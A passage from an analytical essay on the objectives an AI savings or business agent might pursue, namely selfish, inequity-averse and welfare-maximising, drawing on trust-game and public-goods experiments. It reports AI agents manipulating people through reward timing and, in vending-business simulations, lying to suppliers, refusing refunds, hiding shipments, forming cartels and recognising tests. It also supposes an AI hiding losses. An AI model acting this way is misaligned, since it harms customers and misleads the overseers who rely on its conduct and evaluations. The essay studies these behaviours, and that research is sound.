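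The experiment is limited in what it can show about savings products because the sums were small, the game was short, and its end was fixed. The investor model had also learned only from random repayments, so its predictions could be wrong when the trustee behaved in ways the first group had never encountered, as Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge. But this last limitation gives depositors little protection, because the model learned from only about 2,300 decisions, and a company with a live product could collect far more data, including people's reactions to its own agent.

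Another experiment in the same paper shows that a rule fixing the total an agent must pay out can still leave it plenty of room to manipulate people through timing. Each of the 157 participants chose 100 times between two squares on a screen, either of which might carry a reward. The AI had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, and tried to make people prefer one of them. It gave the favoured square its rewards early, and placed the other square's rewards on turns when it predicted the person wouldn't pick that square. Participants chose the favoured square 70% of the time. Similarly, a savings agent required to meet an average repayment over the year could still repay more before a customer decides whether to increase her deposit and less afterwards.

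Zhang and colleagues ran the same procedure with language models as the investors. The earnings-maximising trustee took 377 units from GPT-3.5, which kept investing despite poor repayments. It did much worse against the others. Gemini-1.5 finished slightly ahead of it, by 224 units to 205, and GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also finished ahead because they sent little regardless of what they got back. But they also sent little to a trustee that aimed for an equal outcome, so both sides earned less than they could have. All four models are old, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would invest. They do show that the method works on software as well as on people, which will matter if people's agents start depositing money with companies' agents.

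### Extortion

A trustee who always repays slightly more than the break-even share offers the investor a poor deal that is still better than none. Economists have tested how people respond to such offers, mostly with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2012 Press and Dyson proved that this game has strategies they called extortionate, which link the two players' gains so that one player always gets the larger part.

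In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) programmed a computer with two such strategies. The harsher one defects in the first round and never cooperates in the round after the human defects. It cooperates 69% of the time after both players cooperate, and 54% of the time after it defects against a cooperating human. Over many rounds, it gains about three times as much as the human, measured from what each would earn if both always defected. The human does best by cooperating every time. With payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, this earns the human about 1.9 a round and the computer about 3.7.

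Sixty first-year biology students in Germany played 60 rounds against either an extortionate program or a generous one, which never earns more than its partner. They didn't know they faced a computer or how long the game would last. The extortioners earned more than their human partners, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did. The harsh extortioner earned about 19 cents a round and the mild one about 21, while both generous programs earned nearly 24. People cooperated with extortioners 34.2% of the time and with generous programs 67.7% of the time. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all.

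The refusals cost them money. A participant who cut their cooperation by 10% lost 1.1 cents a round, while the harsh extortioner lost 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants wrote afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their choices. If depositors behaved the same way, a selfish agent that offered them the bare minimum would be acting against its own interests.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that the result depended on two details of the design. They had 256 students in China play against either the harsher extortioner or its generous counterpart, varied whether the students knew they were playing a fixed computer program, and ran either 60 or 500 rounds. So that students wouldn't know which round was last, they told them that after the planned number of rounds, the game would have a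 10% chance of ending each round.

When people didn't know they were playing a computer, generosity earned more than extortion over both 60 and 500 rounds, as Hilbe and colleagues had found. When they knew, the two strategies did about equally well over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds extortion earned 2.94 points a round and generosity earned 2.26. People cooperated with the two programs at similar rates, 68% and 65%, and half of the extortioners averaged more than the 3 points a round available from constant mutual cooperation.

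Extortion by a machine looks more plausible where dealings are frequent, as with an agent that negotiates prices every day, than with a savings agent. A savings agent does seem to fit the conditions that favour extortion, since the depositor knows that it is software and the relationship may be long. But the students played 500 rounds in a single experiment, with pen and paper to record the results, whereas 500 monthly deposits would take almost 42 years. The students also knew only that the program was fixed, not that it had been built to profit from them, and they had no way to leave. Wang and colleagues note that an outside option would protect people. This agrees with the algebra above, where a competing offer raises the lowest share that the selfish trustee can get away with returning.

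Experiments with people have had similar results. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021), D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo found that people try to extort one another, but succeed only in games where neither side could do better by changing its own strategy. In other games, trying to extort only destroys cooperation. Power over the relationship helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, in a treatment that allowed players to be replaced, extortioners earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for others in the same position.

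Paying people to win also encourages extortion. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes extortionate players who outdid their partners yet earned less from the game than generous players. Only a €10 bonus made extortion profitable. A deployer who rewards an agent for outdoing its customers, rather than for what it earns, could therefore end up with unhappy customers and lower earnings.

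### Language models told to maximise a balance

The trustee that Dezfouli and colleagues trained had only five possible actions and no knowledge outside the game, whereas a language model running a business can write emails, promise refunds and invent competitors. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in business, gives models this freedom in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, haggling by email, setting prices and dealing with complaints. The model's primary goal, according to its instructions, is to maximise profits and its bank balance. The instructions also say, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". In a separate arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

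These instructions come close to the self-interested objective, and models given them have behaved very differently. The balances below are averages over five or six solo runs, and the descriptions come mainly from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
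| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. Several cases are fairly clear. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by roughly 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have done business with that distributor for months, when it had been three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed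 to get. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price.

Customers fared badly too. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Opus 5 ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. According to the fan site Claude World, an older model, Opus 4.6, listed "refund avoidance" among its successes at the end of its year and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

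The algebra may explain how the agent treated customers. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the factors that drive sales, but doesn't mention how the agent handled earlier complaints. If refusing a refund doesn't reduce later sales, every complaint is in effect a last round, and an agent that cares only about its balance has no reason to pay. A real vending business can damage its reputation by refusing refunds, though perhaps not much among passers-by.

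Lying to suppliers is less clearly profitable. The invented soda price worked, and Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 won a 40% discount by falsely claiming to buy exclusively from one supplier. But the model with the highest balance never lied. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that honesty lowers profit, since the testers found no deception in that model and it earned much less than its predecessors. However, it also fell for scam suppliers, which honesty doesn't require. These models differ in skill as well as honesty, so their balances can't isolate the effect of honesty. A better test would run the same model with and without an instruction to deal honestly. The table does show that an instruction to maximise profit leaves much of a model's behaviour unspecified, and that its training determines the rest.

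Some models also tried to reduce competition. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This is sound strategy for a self-interested agent, because it can offer others a worse share once they have no alternatives. Cartels also deprive customers of alternatives, though selfish members are unreliable partners. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an arena test in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed reports that in a July round with the same three models, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

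Simulations may be a poor guide to how these models treat real customers, because the models can recognize a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' finding that the more recent Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that it was being tested and recalled details from the paper describing the test. It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. A model that treats a customer as fictional may refuse a refund it would give a real person, or give one because it expects to be graded.

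Andon Labs has since run tests with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, under rules that required easy refunds and banned unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money. The results listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to twelve sales, too few to show how any of the models treats a customer who wants a refund.

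## What an inequity-averse AI does with entrusted money

A selfish agent has no reason to repay a customer who is about to leave. An inequity-averse agent may repay her, because keeping her money would put the company further ahead of her. Whether it repays her depends on β, the weight it gives to being ahead, and on what it counts as each side's earnings.

### When the trustee repays

In the last round, a trustee that is ahead has a score of *X* − β(*X* − *Y*). Repaying one unit lowers *X* by 1 and raises *Y* by 1, so the gap shrinks by 2 and the score changes by 2β − 1, which is positive only if β is above 1/2. Each further unit has the same effect until the two sides are equal. After that, each unit would put the trustee further behind and lower its score by 1 + 2α, where α is the weight on being behind. A trustee with β above 1/2 therefore repays enough to make the two sides equal, and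 one with β below 1/2 repays nothing.

This makes the agent very sensitive to a small error in the weight. With a weight of 0.51 it closes the whole gap, and with 0.49 it behaves like a selfish agent. People often choose something in between. In an experiment Fehr and Schmidt cite, one player simply divided a sum of money with another, and about 60% of the dividers gave something but less than half, which nobody following the formula would do. Fehr and Schmidt's remedy is a penalty that grows faster than the gap, so that a player narrows the gap without closing it. A designer could give an AI the same kind of penalty.

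The threshold of 1/2 also assumes that every unit the trustee gives up reaches the investor. More generally, β must exceed the amount the trustee gives up divided by the amount by which the repayment narrows the gap. If a transfer fee took 20% of each repayment, giving up one unit would narrow the gap by only 1.8 units, and β would have to be above 0.56.

In earlier rounds a lower β can be enough. At 0.3, each unit repaid lowers the trustee's score by 0.4 points instead of a full point, so a modest prospect of further deposits can make up for the loss. Ray, King-Casas and colleagues, in *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, simulated the ten-round game with trustees whose β was either 0.3 or 0.7. In one game, the investor initially considered the two kinds equally likely, sent 15 units and got 30 back. The investor then put the chance of facing the fairer kind at about 75%. But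 the trustee's β was 0.3, and its later repayments were poor, apart from attempts to coax the investor back in rounds five and seven. A savings agent whose β is too low could similarly look fair for months.

*Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making* (Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith, 2022) tests last-round behavior with trained agents in a five-round game. Some agents' rewards included a weight on the other player's earnings and a penalty for any gap between the two players' earnings. As trustees in the final round, these agents kept nearly everything less often than selfish agents did, by 34 percentage points with one learning method and 22 with another. The researchers drew both weights at random between 0 and 0.5. By the algebra above, such a trustee repays in the last round if the weight on the other player plus twice the penalty weight exceeds 1. If the weights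 were evenly spread, about a quarter of the agents would meet this condition, so the results roughly match the theory.

### How the starting point changes the repayment

In the standard ten-round game, only the investor starts each round with 20 units. If the investor sends *s* units, the trustee must repay 2*s* − 10 to equalize earnings, which leaves the investor with 10 + *s*. An investor who sends 10 gains nothing, and one who sends 6 loses 4. If the investor sends less than 5, the trustee ends up behind even when it keeps everything, so it repays nothing.

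If the trustee also starts each round with 20, it must repay 2*s*, or two thirds of the tripled sum, to make the two payoffs equal. The investor then ends with 20 + *s*, and so profits from any investment.

| Investor sends | Repayment if the trustee starts with 0 | Investor's gain | Repayment if the trustee starts with 20 | Investor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −4 | 8 | +4 |
| 6 | 2 | −4 | 12 | +6 |
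| 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | +10 |
| 20 | 30 | +10 | 40 | +20 |

The two halves of the table differ only in how much money the trustee starts with. The trustee's objective and the amounts the investor sends are the same in both.

Starting the trustee with nothing is especially hard on cautious investors. An investor who tests an unfamiliar agent with 6 of their 20 units gets 2 back. They would probably conclude that the agent was cheating them and stop, although sending all 20 would have left them 10 units better off. Fehr and Schmidt describe the same pattern in wage experiments, where an inequity-averse worker works harder only if the wage puts them ahead of the firm. Ciriolo, in *Inequity aversion and trustees' reciprocity in the trust game*, reports that many trustees aim for an equal division, and suggests that unequal fees for turning up to an experiment may therefore deter people from trusting.

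But human trustees don't always adjust for how much money each side started with. Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Equal distribution or equal payoffs?*, analysed an experiment in which 48 investors and 48 trustees each started a round with 10 or 40 units and played all four combinations. When the investor had 10 and the trustee had 40, the trustee would have had to return everything to get as near to equality as possible. Trustees returned 22% on average, the same as when the investor was richer. When both started with the same amount, trustees returned 24% in one case and 29% in the other, while equality required two thirds.

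Rodriguez-Lara concludes that trustees were returning a favour instead of equalising earnings. But by the paper's definition, a reciprocal trustee returns at least a third, and the averages were lower. Between 28% and 42% of trustees returned nothing, depending on the combination, and selfish trustees would also ignore starting money. The samples were also small, with 22 to 31 trustees receiving money in each combination. The result is still a reason not to assume that an AI trained on the formula would repay as people do.

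### A trustee trained to equalise earnings

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second trustee the same way as their earnings-maximising one, but with a different reward. The second trustee's reward was zero for each of the first nine rounds. In the tenth, it was minus the absolute difference between the two players' total earnings, so the highest possible reward was zero.

When 155 people played against this trustee, the final earnings gap was smaller than with the earnings-maximising trustee or one that repaid at random. It repaid more than the earnings-maximising trustee, and people's investments rose over the rounds. When they sent about 10 units, it returned around 30% of the tripled sum, which left each side with about 20. When they sent less than 5, no repayment could equalise that round's earnings. Early in the game it responded to such small investments with large repayments, which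 encouraged people to send more. Later its repayments became proportional to what they sent.

This trustee aimed to minimise the gap between the two players' final totals, so it got a perfect score whether both finished with 150 units or both with 300. If the investor sends *S* units in total over the ten rounds, the trustee must repay 2*S* − 100 in total to make the players equal, which is possible whenever *S* is at least 50.

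The reward gave the trustee a reason to avoid very small deposits, but no direct reason to prefer large deposits to medium ones. Dezfouli and colleagues think the trustee encouraged high investments because these let it balance the totals later. Investors benefited only as a side effect of the game's rules. If both players had started each round with 20 units, their totals would have been equal without any deposits, and a trustee that frightened its investor away in the first round would have got a perfect score.

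Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, a trustee that ends the original game with the same amount as the investor scores 100 + *S*, so its score rises with *S*, the amount the investor sends. An agent meant to make money for both sides needs an objective that counts earnings as well as the gap between the two sides' payoffs.

### Repaying richer investors less

*Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2024) tested how trustees respond when the investor has more at stake. The 128 participants, mostly students at Bocconi University in Italy, played a simple trust game. If the investor stayed out, both players got €4. If the investor trusted the trustee, the trustee could either share, which gave them €8 each, or take €11 and leave the investor with nothing. Half of the participants played a version that doubled the investor's payoffs but not the trustee's, so the investor got €8 for staying out and €16 if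 the trustee shared.

Doubling the investor's payoffs should make a trustee who feels guilty about disappointing people share more often, because the investor hopes for €16, but it should make an inequity-averse trustee share less often, because sharing leaves the trustee €8 behind. Trustees shared in 44.1% of their choices in the original version and in 20.3% when the investor's payoffs doubled. Investors' willingness to trust fell from 34.4% to 14.1%.

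Stringhi takes this as strong evidence for inequity aversion. The direction of the change supports that reading, but its size fits the formula less well. In the original version, sharing costs the trustee €3 and closes a gap of €11, so it requires a β of at least 3/11, or about 0.27. Working from bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less, which would put sharing close to the observed 44.1%. With the doubled payoffs, the required β is (3 + 8α)/11. Fehr and Schmidt assume that everyone minds being behind at least as much as being ahead, which makes the required β at least 1, a value they rule out. On their assumptions nobody should have shared, yet trustees shared a fifth of the time.

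Some of those trustees must have had another motive, or have minded being ahead more than being behind. Guilt may have been that motive, because trustees who believed that investors expected them to share did so more often. Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Rodriguez-Lara found no effect of starting money, but cites Xiao and Bicchieri's *When equality trumps reciprocity*, in which trustees tended not to pay investors back if doing so would increase inequality.

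An AI that compared total wealth and had a large enough α would withhold money from richer customers, as most of Stringhi's trustees did. A good reason not to build one is that richer customers would stay away if they expected this. In both versions of Stringhi's game, investors gained on average from trusting a trustee who was at least 50% likely to share, but those facing the doubled payoffs expected less sharing and trusted less than half as often as the others. Each refusal to trust also cost the pair more, since sharing would have added €12 to their combined earnings instead of €8.

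A savings agent also differs from Stringhi's trustees in who keeps the money. The trustees were poorer than the investors they disappointed, but when a finance company's agent repays a rich customer less, the company keeps the difference and poorer customers get none of it. If the agent also counted the company's whole wealth, it would find the company richer than nearly every customer and repay those customers in full. In either case, a customer's wealth seems a poor basis for repayment, because it doesn't affect what the agent earned with the deposit.

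The agent could instead compare how much each side gains or loses relative to what they would get if the investor stayed out. In the version with doubled payoffs, the investor gains €8 and the trustee €4 if the trustee shares. If the trustee takes, the investor loses €8 and the trustee gains €7. With α at zero, a trustee that compares gains needs a β of only 3/15, or 0.2, to share, but it still needs 0.27 in the original version. Doubling the investor's stake would therefore make this trustee more willing to share, the opposite of what people did.

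### Inequity aversion as a training reward

Researchers have mostly trained inequity-averse agents in multiplayer video games in which a group must look after a shared resource. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) added Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties to the rewards of agents in two such games, each with five players. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from the water supply, which brings the cleaner no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the players leave enough of them unpicked. Purely self-interested agents did badly in both games.

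Aversion to being ahead worked well in Cleanup, where groups ended up with two agents doing most of the cleaning. It worked only when most of the group had it, because the other agents could exploit those that cleaned. Aversion to being behind worked better in Harvest. It led agents to fine those that picked too much, and even one agent with this aversion could be enough for a group. But the fines wasted so much of the group's reward that Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient.

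Their best results came with a β of 0.05, which isn't comparable to the trustee's threshold of 0.5 because the penalty in these games applies at every step to a running sum of rewards. An agent that gets ahead by one apple is penalized repeatedly until the sum fades. If 95% of the sum carried over from each step to the next, the penalties for a one-apple lead would total 0.05 × 20 = 1, as much as the apple was worth. A designer who copies a weight from one of these papers into an agent that settles accounts once a month could get a far weaker penalty than intended.

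*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) compares inequity aversion with an objective that rewards high earnings for both players as well as equal earnings. The experiments used pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which half of cleaning attempts failed.

| What each agent maximised | Cleanup: runs in which both cleaned | Cleanup: joint reward per step | Harvest: joint reward per step |
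|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| The average reward of the pair | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Its own reward less penalties for gaps | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| High and equal rewards for both | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The inequity-averse agents reduced the gap in Cleanup mainly because the one that didn't clean left some apples for the other. They did little extra cleaning. In Harvest they earned less than selfish agents, but that comparison is weak because Wei and colleagues ran each method there with only one random seed. When Wei and colleagues strengthened the fairness preference in their own objective, the agents divided the rewards and the work more evenly, but the total amount of cleaning hardly changed.

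Inequity aversion did better in the 2026 experiments by Mohamed and colleagues. The most productive group in their five-player Cleanup game collected 1,530 apples, with each agent valuing the others' average reward alongside its own. But two of the five did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The best inequity-averse group collected about 12% less, and each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. If a fair division matters at all, that loss seems reasonable.

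This group succeeded because its agents compared expected future rewards as well as past ones. When agents compared only past rewards, an agent that had just eaten an apple appeared far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples were about to grow for the cleaner. With a strong penalty for being ahead, those agents stopped eating. A savings agent could make a similar mistake if it compared the two sides while some of the money was still invested.

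None of these games has a depositor or a repayment, and all the players are the same kind of agent, so the games are better evidence about how the penalties work in training than about how customers would fare.

### Levelling down

An objective that penalises gaps can make destroying money worthwhile. This happened in Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest, where an agent could fire a beam that took 1 point from itself and 50 from its target. Inequity-averse agents that saw each other's true rewards fired at one another or almost stopped harvesting, and finished with a joint score of −1,935. With two players, an agent that is far behind loses 1 point by firing but narrows the gap by 49, so any α (the weight on being behind) above about 0.02 is enough to make it fire.

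A designer can remove this incentive by setting α to zero, keeping β below 1 and still counting the agent's own earnings. The score is then the smaller of *X* and (1 − β)*X* + β*Y*. It never falls when either side earns more, so the agent has no reason to make one side poorer unless the other gains. If β is also above 1/2, the agent still repays up to equality in the last round. The remaining danger is that repeated penalties on a running sum can add up to an effective β above 1. This may be another reason some of the agents in Cleanup stopped eating.

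The drawback of setting α to zero is that the agent gives the investor's earnings no weight once the investor is ahead. An agent that compares total wealth also keeps everything in the last round if, before the deposit, the investor was richer than the agent by more than four times the amount sent.

### Knowing what the other side has

The formula needs a figure for *Y*, and a company rarely knows what a customer owns. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by letting every agent see everyone's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues instead had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what happened to it, then use what it had learned to estimate others' rewards from what it saw happen to them. The group that shared the cleaning evenly used these estimates to judge who was ahead.

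When agents could see only the area around themselves, they estimated each other's current rewards as accurately as before, but cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed because of their forecasts of future rewards. Each agent based these forecasts on views of other parts of the map, and reacted to leads it didn't have. Removing the forecasts partly restored cooperation. Differences in what agents valued also caused problems. When two of the five agents got twice as much reward from an apple, they ended up with about twice the return, whichever method the group used. An AI that tried to forecast customers' finances from their spending could have both problems.

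A trustee can avoid most of this by comparing gains, which requires only its own records. The investor gains *r* − *s* and the trustee gains 3*s* − *r*, so their gains are equal when *r* = 2*s*, whatever either owned beforehand. This is the same two-thirds repayment as when both players start with 20. However, a real deposit also involves costs and losses that somebody has to bear.

### Ignoring intentions

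Fehr and Schmidt's function scores outcomes regardless of why they came about, but people's judgments also depend on the cause. In a 1995 experiment by Blount, one player was offered part of a sum and could reject it, leaving both players with nothing. Some people rejected unequal offers even when a random device had made them, but they demanded significantly more when the other player had chosen the offer.

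Fehr and Schmidt reply that their weights can stand in for a concern with intentions, because people usually judge intentions by how fair the outcome is. They accept that Blount's result implies different weights in the two conditions. An AI with fixed weights would treat both conditions the same.

Suppose an investor sends nothing for five rounds of the standard game, keeping 100 units, and then sends all 20 in each of the last five. A trustee that equalises total earnings returns 100 in all, which is only what the investor sent. An investor who sent everything in all ten rounds would get back 30 for every 20. The first investor gets the lower return whether they held back because they were greedy, cautious or ill. A trustee that equalised gains instead would return 40 for every 20 to both investors.

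I would not count this blindness to intentions as a serious fault in a savings agent. Customers can check a rule based on amounts more easily than a judgment of their motives, and an investor can't take more than the trustee chooses to return. Intentions matter more when the AI hands over money, because the recipient can keep it. The agents that Hughes and colleagues trained to dislike being ahead were similarly easy to exploit, because they kept cleaning for others who did none of the work.

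## What a welfare-maximising AI does with shared money

An agent that maximises total earnings doesn't need to know who has earned more. But in the trust game, it has no direct reason to repay.

### Why repayment cancels out

In each round of the standard game, the two players' earnings add up to 20 + 2*s* however much the trustee repays, since a repayment only moves money from one to the other. Over ten rounds the total is 200 + 2*S*, where *S* is everything the investor sends, so it can range from 200 to 600. A trustee that maximises this total therefore repays only so that the investor will send more in later rounds. No rounds follow the tenth, so any repayment in that round, from nothing to the full 3*s*, gives the same total.

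In the final round, a selfish trustee prefers to keep the money, whereas a welfare-maximising trustee is indifferent between keeping and repaying it. Its choice may depend on incidental features of its training or on small costs that the game leaves out. If a bank took 1% of each repayment, for example, repaying would slightly lower the total, so the welfare-maximising trustee would keep everything. The two trustees differ more in earlier rounds. Repaying doesn't lower the total in the game, so the welfare-maximising trustee will repay whatever amount brings in the largest deposits.

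It will also accept much less if the investor keeps sending money. Suppose the investor sends all 20 units every round as long as the previous repayment was at least 20.

| Repayments | Investor's total | Trustee's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in each of nine rounds, then nothing | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| 30 in every round | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 60 in every round | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The first row is the best result a selfish trustee could get from this investor, and also a perfect result for a welfare-maximising one. The same could happen to the woman with $200. Her money would grow to $600 in total whether the agent paid her $120 on her first deposit and nothing on her second, or $300 each time.

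With several depositors, the agent may even take from one to attract another. Suppose one customer deposits $100 whatever the return, a second deposits $100 only if she gets $350, and the agent triples both deposits. By paying the first customer $250 and the second $350, the agent attracts the second deposit and raises the customers' combined total by $200. But the first customer, who trusted the agent most, gets $50 less than the $300 the agent could have paid without the second deposit. Critics of adding up welfare have long objected that it lets one person's gain cancel another's loss.

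### Whose earnings count, and for how much

The result changes as soon as the AI's side counts for less than the investor. Let λ (lambda) be the weight on each unit that the AI's side earns, while each unit the investor earns has a weight of 1. The score for a round is then:

20 − *s* + *r* + λ(3*s* − *r*) = 20 + (3λ − 1)*s* + (1 − λ)*r*

Each unit repaid now adds 1 − λ to the score. If only the human's earnings count, λ is 0 and each unit adds a full point. If the deployer's earnings count for nine tenths as much as the human's, each unit adds 0.1. In both cases, the trustee repays everything in every round, including the last. In the last round, it is indifferent to how much it repays when λ is 1, and it keeps everything when λ is above 1. A tiny change in λ around 1 can therefore switch the last repayment between everything and nothing, as a tiny change in the weight β can at its own threshold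 in the inequity-averse objective.

A company that received nothing would soon close the product. An agent that looked far enough ahead would keep just enough to cover the company's costs, because closure would end the deposits. It seems simpler for the company to charge a flat fee and have the agent count only the customers' earnings.

The objective can also depart from the plain sum by treating a dollar as worth more to whoever has less. A simple version adds the square roots of the two sides' earnings. When the investor sends 10, a trustee that keeps everything leaves the investor with 10 and itself with 30, for a score of about 8.6. Repaying 10 leaves each with 20 and gives the highest possible score, about 8.9. An inequity-averse trustee with β above 1/2 makes the same repayment. If the designer applied the square root to total wealth instead, an extra dollar for a finance company would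 add almost nothing to the score, and the agent would pass nearly all of the proceeds to the customer.

The square root also makes the agent more careful with risk. An agent that maximises the expected sum prefers an even chance of $620 or nothing to a certain $300, because the gamble pays $310 on average. Most savers would probably take the $300.

Researchers can't determine mathematically which of these scores is right. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of AI systems that learn economic policies, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note that researchers must decide whose preferences to sample and which welfare function to use to combine them. A simple majority vote, for example, can shut out people with legitimate minority views.

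### Being trusted as a target

In this game, anything that persuades the investor to send more increases both trust and the total. A designer might conclude that the agent should simply maximise people's trust in it. Some people have also proposed this goal for far more powerful AI systems.

The argument for giving an AI the final goal of being trusted is that trust takes a long time to build and a single exposed lie can destroy it. Such an agent would need trust indefinitely, whereas a swindler needs it only until the money arrives, so honesty might be the agent's safest plan. It would also have a reason to find out what people value, without anybody having to write those values down. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a selfish trustee that built up trust and then exploited it, which an agent that valued trust for its own sake would have had no reason to do.

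But trust and welfare rise together in this game only because the money triples. With a multiplier of *m*, the total is 20 + (*m* − 1)*s*. If the agent's trades lose money and *m* is 0.9, every unit deposited lowers the total by 0.1. A welfare-maximising agent would then advise people to keep their money, while a trust-maximising agent would still try to attract deposits.

A welfare-maximising AI could hide its losses of shared money. The case for honesty depends on lies eventually coming out, which becomes less likely as an agent gets better at deceiving people. Exposure may also do the AI little harm, since people often stay loyal to someone they have caught lying if they believe that person is on their side.

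An agent can also raise a measure of trust without earning more trust. If the measure is a survey, it can pester customers for good ratings, and if the measure is the amount on deposit, it can make withdrawals difficult. An agent that maximised average trust could turn sceptical customers away. An agent that gives most weight to trust this year may also benefit from a quick deception, while one that gives equal weight to trust in the distant future could mistreat its present customers to win over a larger number later.

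Supporters can reply that only freely given and well-informed trust should count, or that the agent must always be honest. Either condition would help, but it would then account for most of the agent's good behaviour, and it is hard to write precisely enough to train on. For a savings agent, a better target is what customers get back, which the company can measure in dollars.

### An AI that shares out a common pool

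The fullest experimental evidence on a welfare-maximising AI comes from *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). Its game reverses the roles, so that the AI gives out money and people decide how much to repay. The experiment shows what happens when an AI tries to maximise what a group of people earns, when some of them may be willing to exploit a generous AI. Because the AI never has to repay anybody, the experiment can't show how a welfare-maximising trustee would treat its investors.

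Four people share a pool that starts at 200 units. In each round the AI, which the instructions call the manager, divides the pool among them. Each player returns any part of what they receive and keeps the rest as earnings. The returned money grows by 40% and goes back into the pool, which can't hold more than 200 units or recover once it reaches zero. The game lasts 40 rounds, but the players don't know this. Their pay depends on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, which gives them a reason to treat each round as if it could be the last.

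An earlier version of the study, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, shows a sample round. Each player received 50, and they returned 14, 0, 0 and 28. Those 42 units grew to 58.8, so a full pool lost more than two thirds of its value in one round. (The main results are the same in both versions, although the earlier one misprints the growth factor as 1.4 instead of 0.4.)

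To keep the pool full, the group must return 1/1.4 of what it receives, or about 71%. The four players can then keep 57 units between them in every round, or nearly 2,300 over the whole game. If they all keep everything in the first round, they get 200 and the game ends.

Koster and colleagues compared the AI with a family of simple rules. Each rule mixes an equal split with a split in proportion to what players returned in the previous round:

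offer to a player = *w* × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − *w*) × pool × (the player's share of all returns)

The split is equal when *w* = 1 and proportional when *w* = 0, and the mixed rule sets *w* at 0.5. Under the equal split, a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 to the pool but gets only a quarter of that, 0.35, in the next round, so a selfish player would return nothing and live off the others. The proportional split removes this incentive as long as the pool is below its limit, because each player gets back 1.4 times what they returned. But a player who returns nothing once receives nothing for the rest of the game, and a player who returns too little gets smaller and smaller offers.

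Much as Dezfouli and colleagues did with their trustees, the researchers trained the AI against neural networks that imitated people. These virtual players learned from 537 games in which people had played under random rules, simple rules or an early version of the AI. The AI's reward was the total that all four players kept over 40 rounds. It earned nothing for equality or for money left in the pool.

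### Earnings, inequality and survival of the pool

In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups of four, with 40 groups under each rule. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for four players ranges from 0, when all earn the same, to 0.75, when one earns everything.

| Who divided the pool | Players' total earnings | Gini coefficient | Games with somebody still active in round 40 | Games with all four still active |
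|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed rule | Low | About 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional rule | Highest of the simple rules | Just under 0.4 | 60% | None |
| Trained AI | About 150% above the proportional rule | Just over 0.2 | 65% | 36% or 55% |

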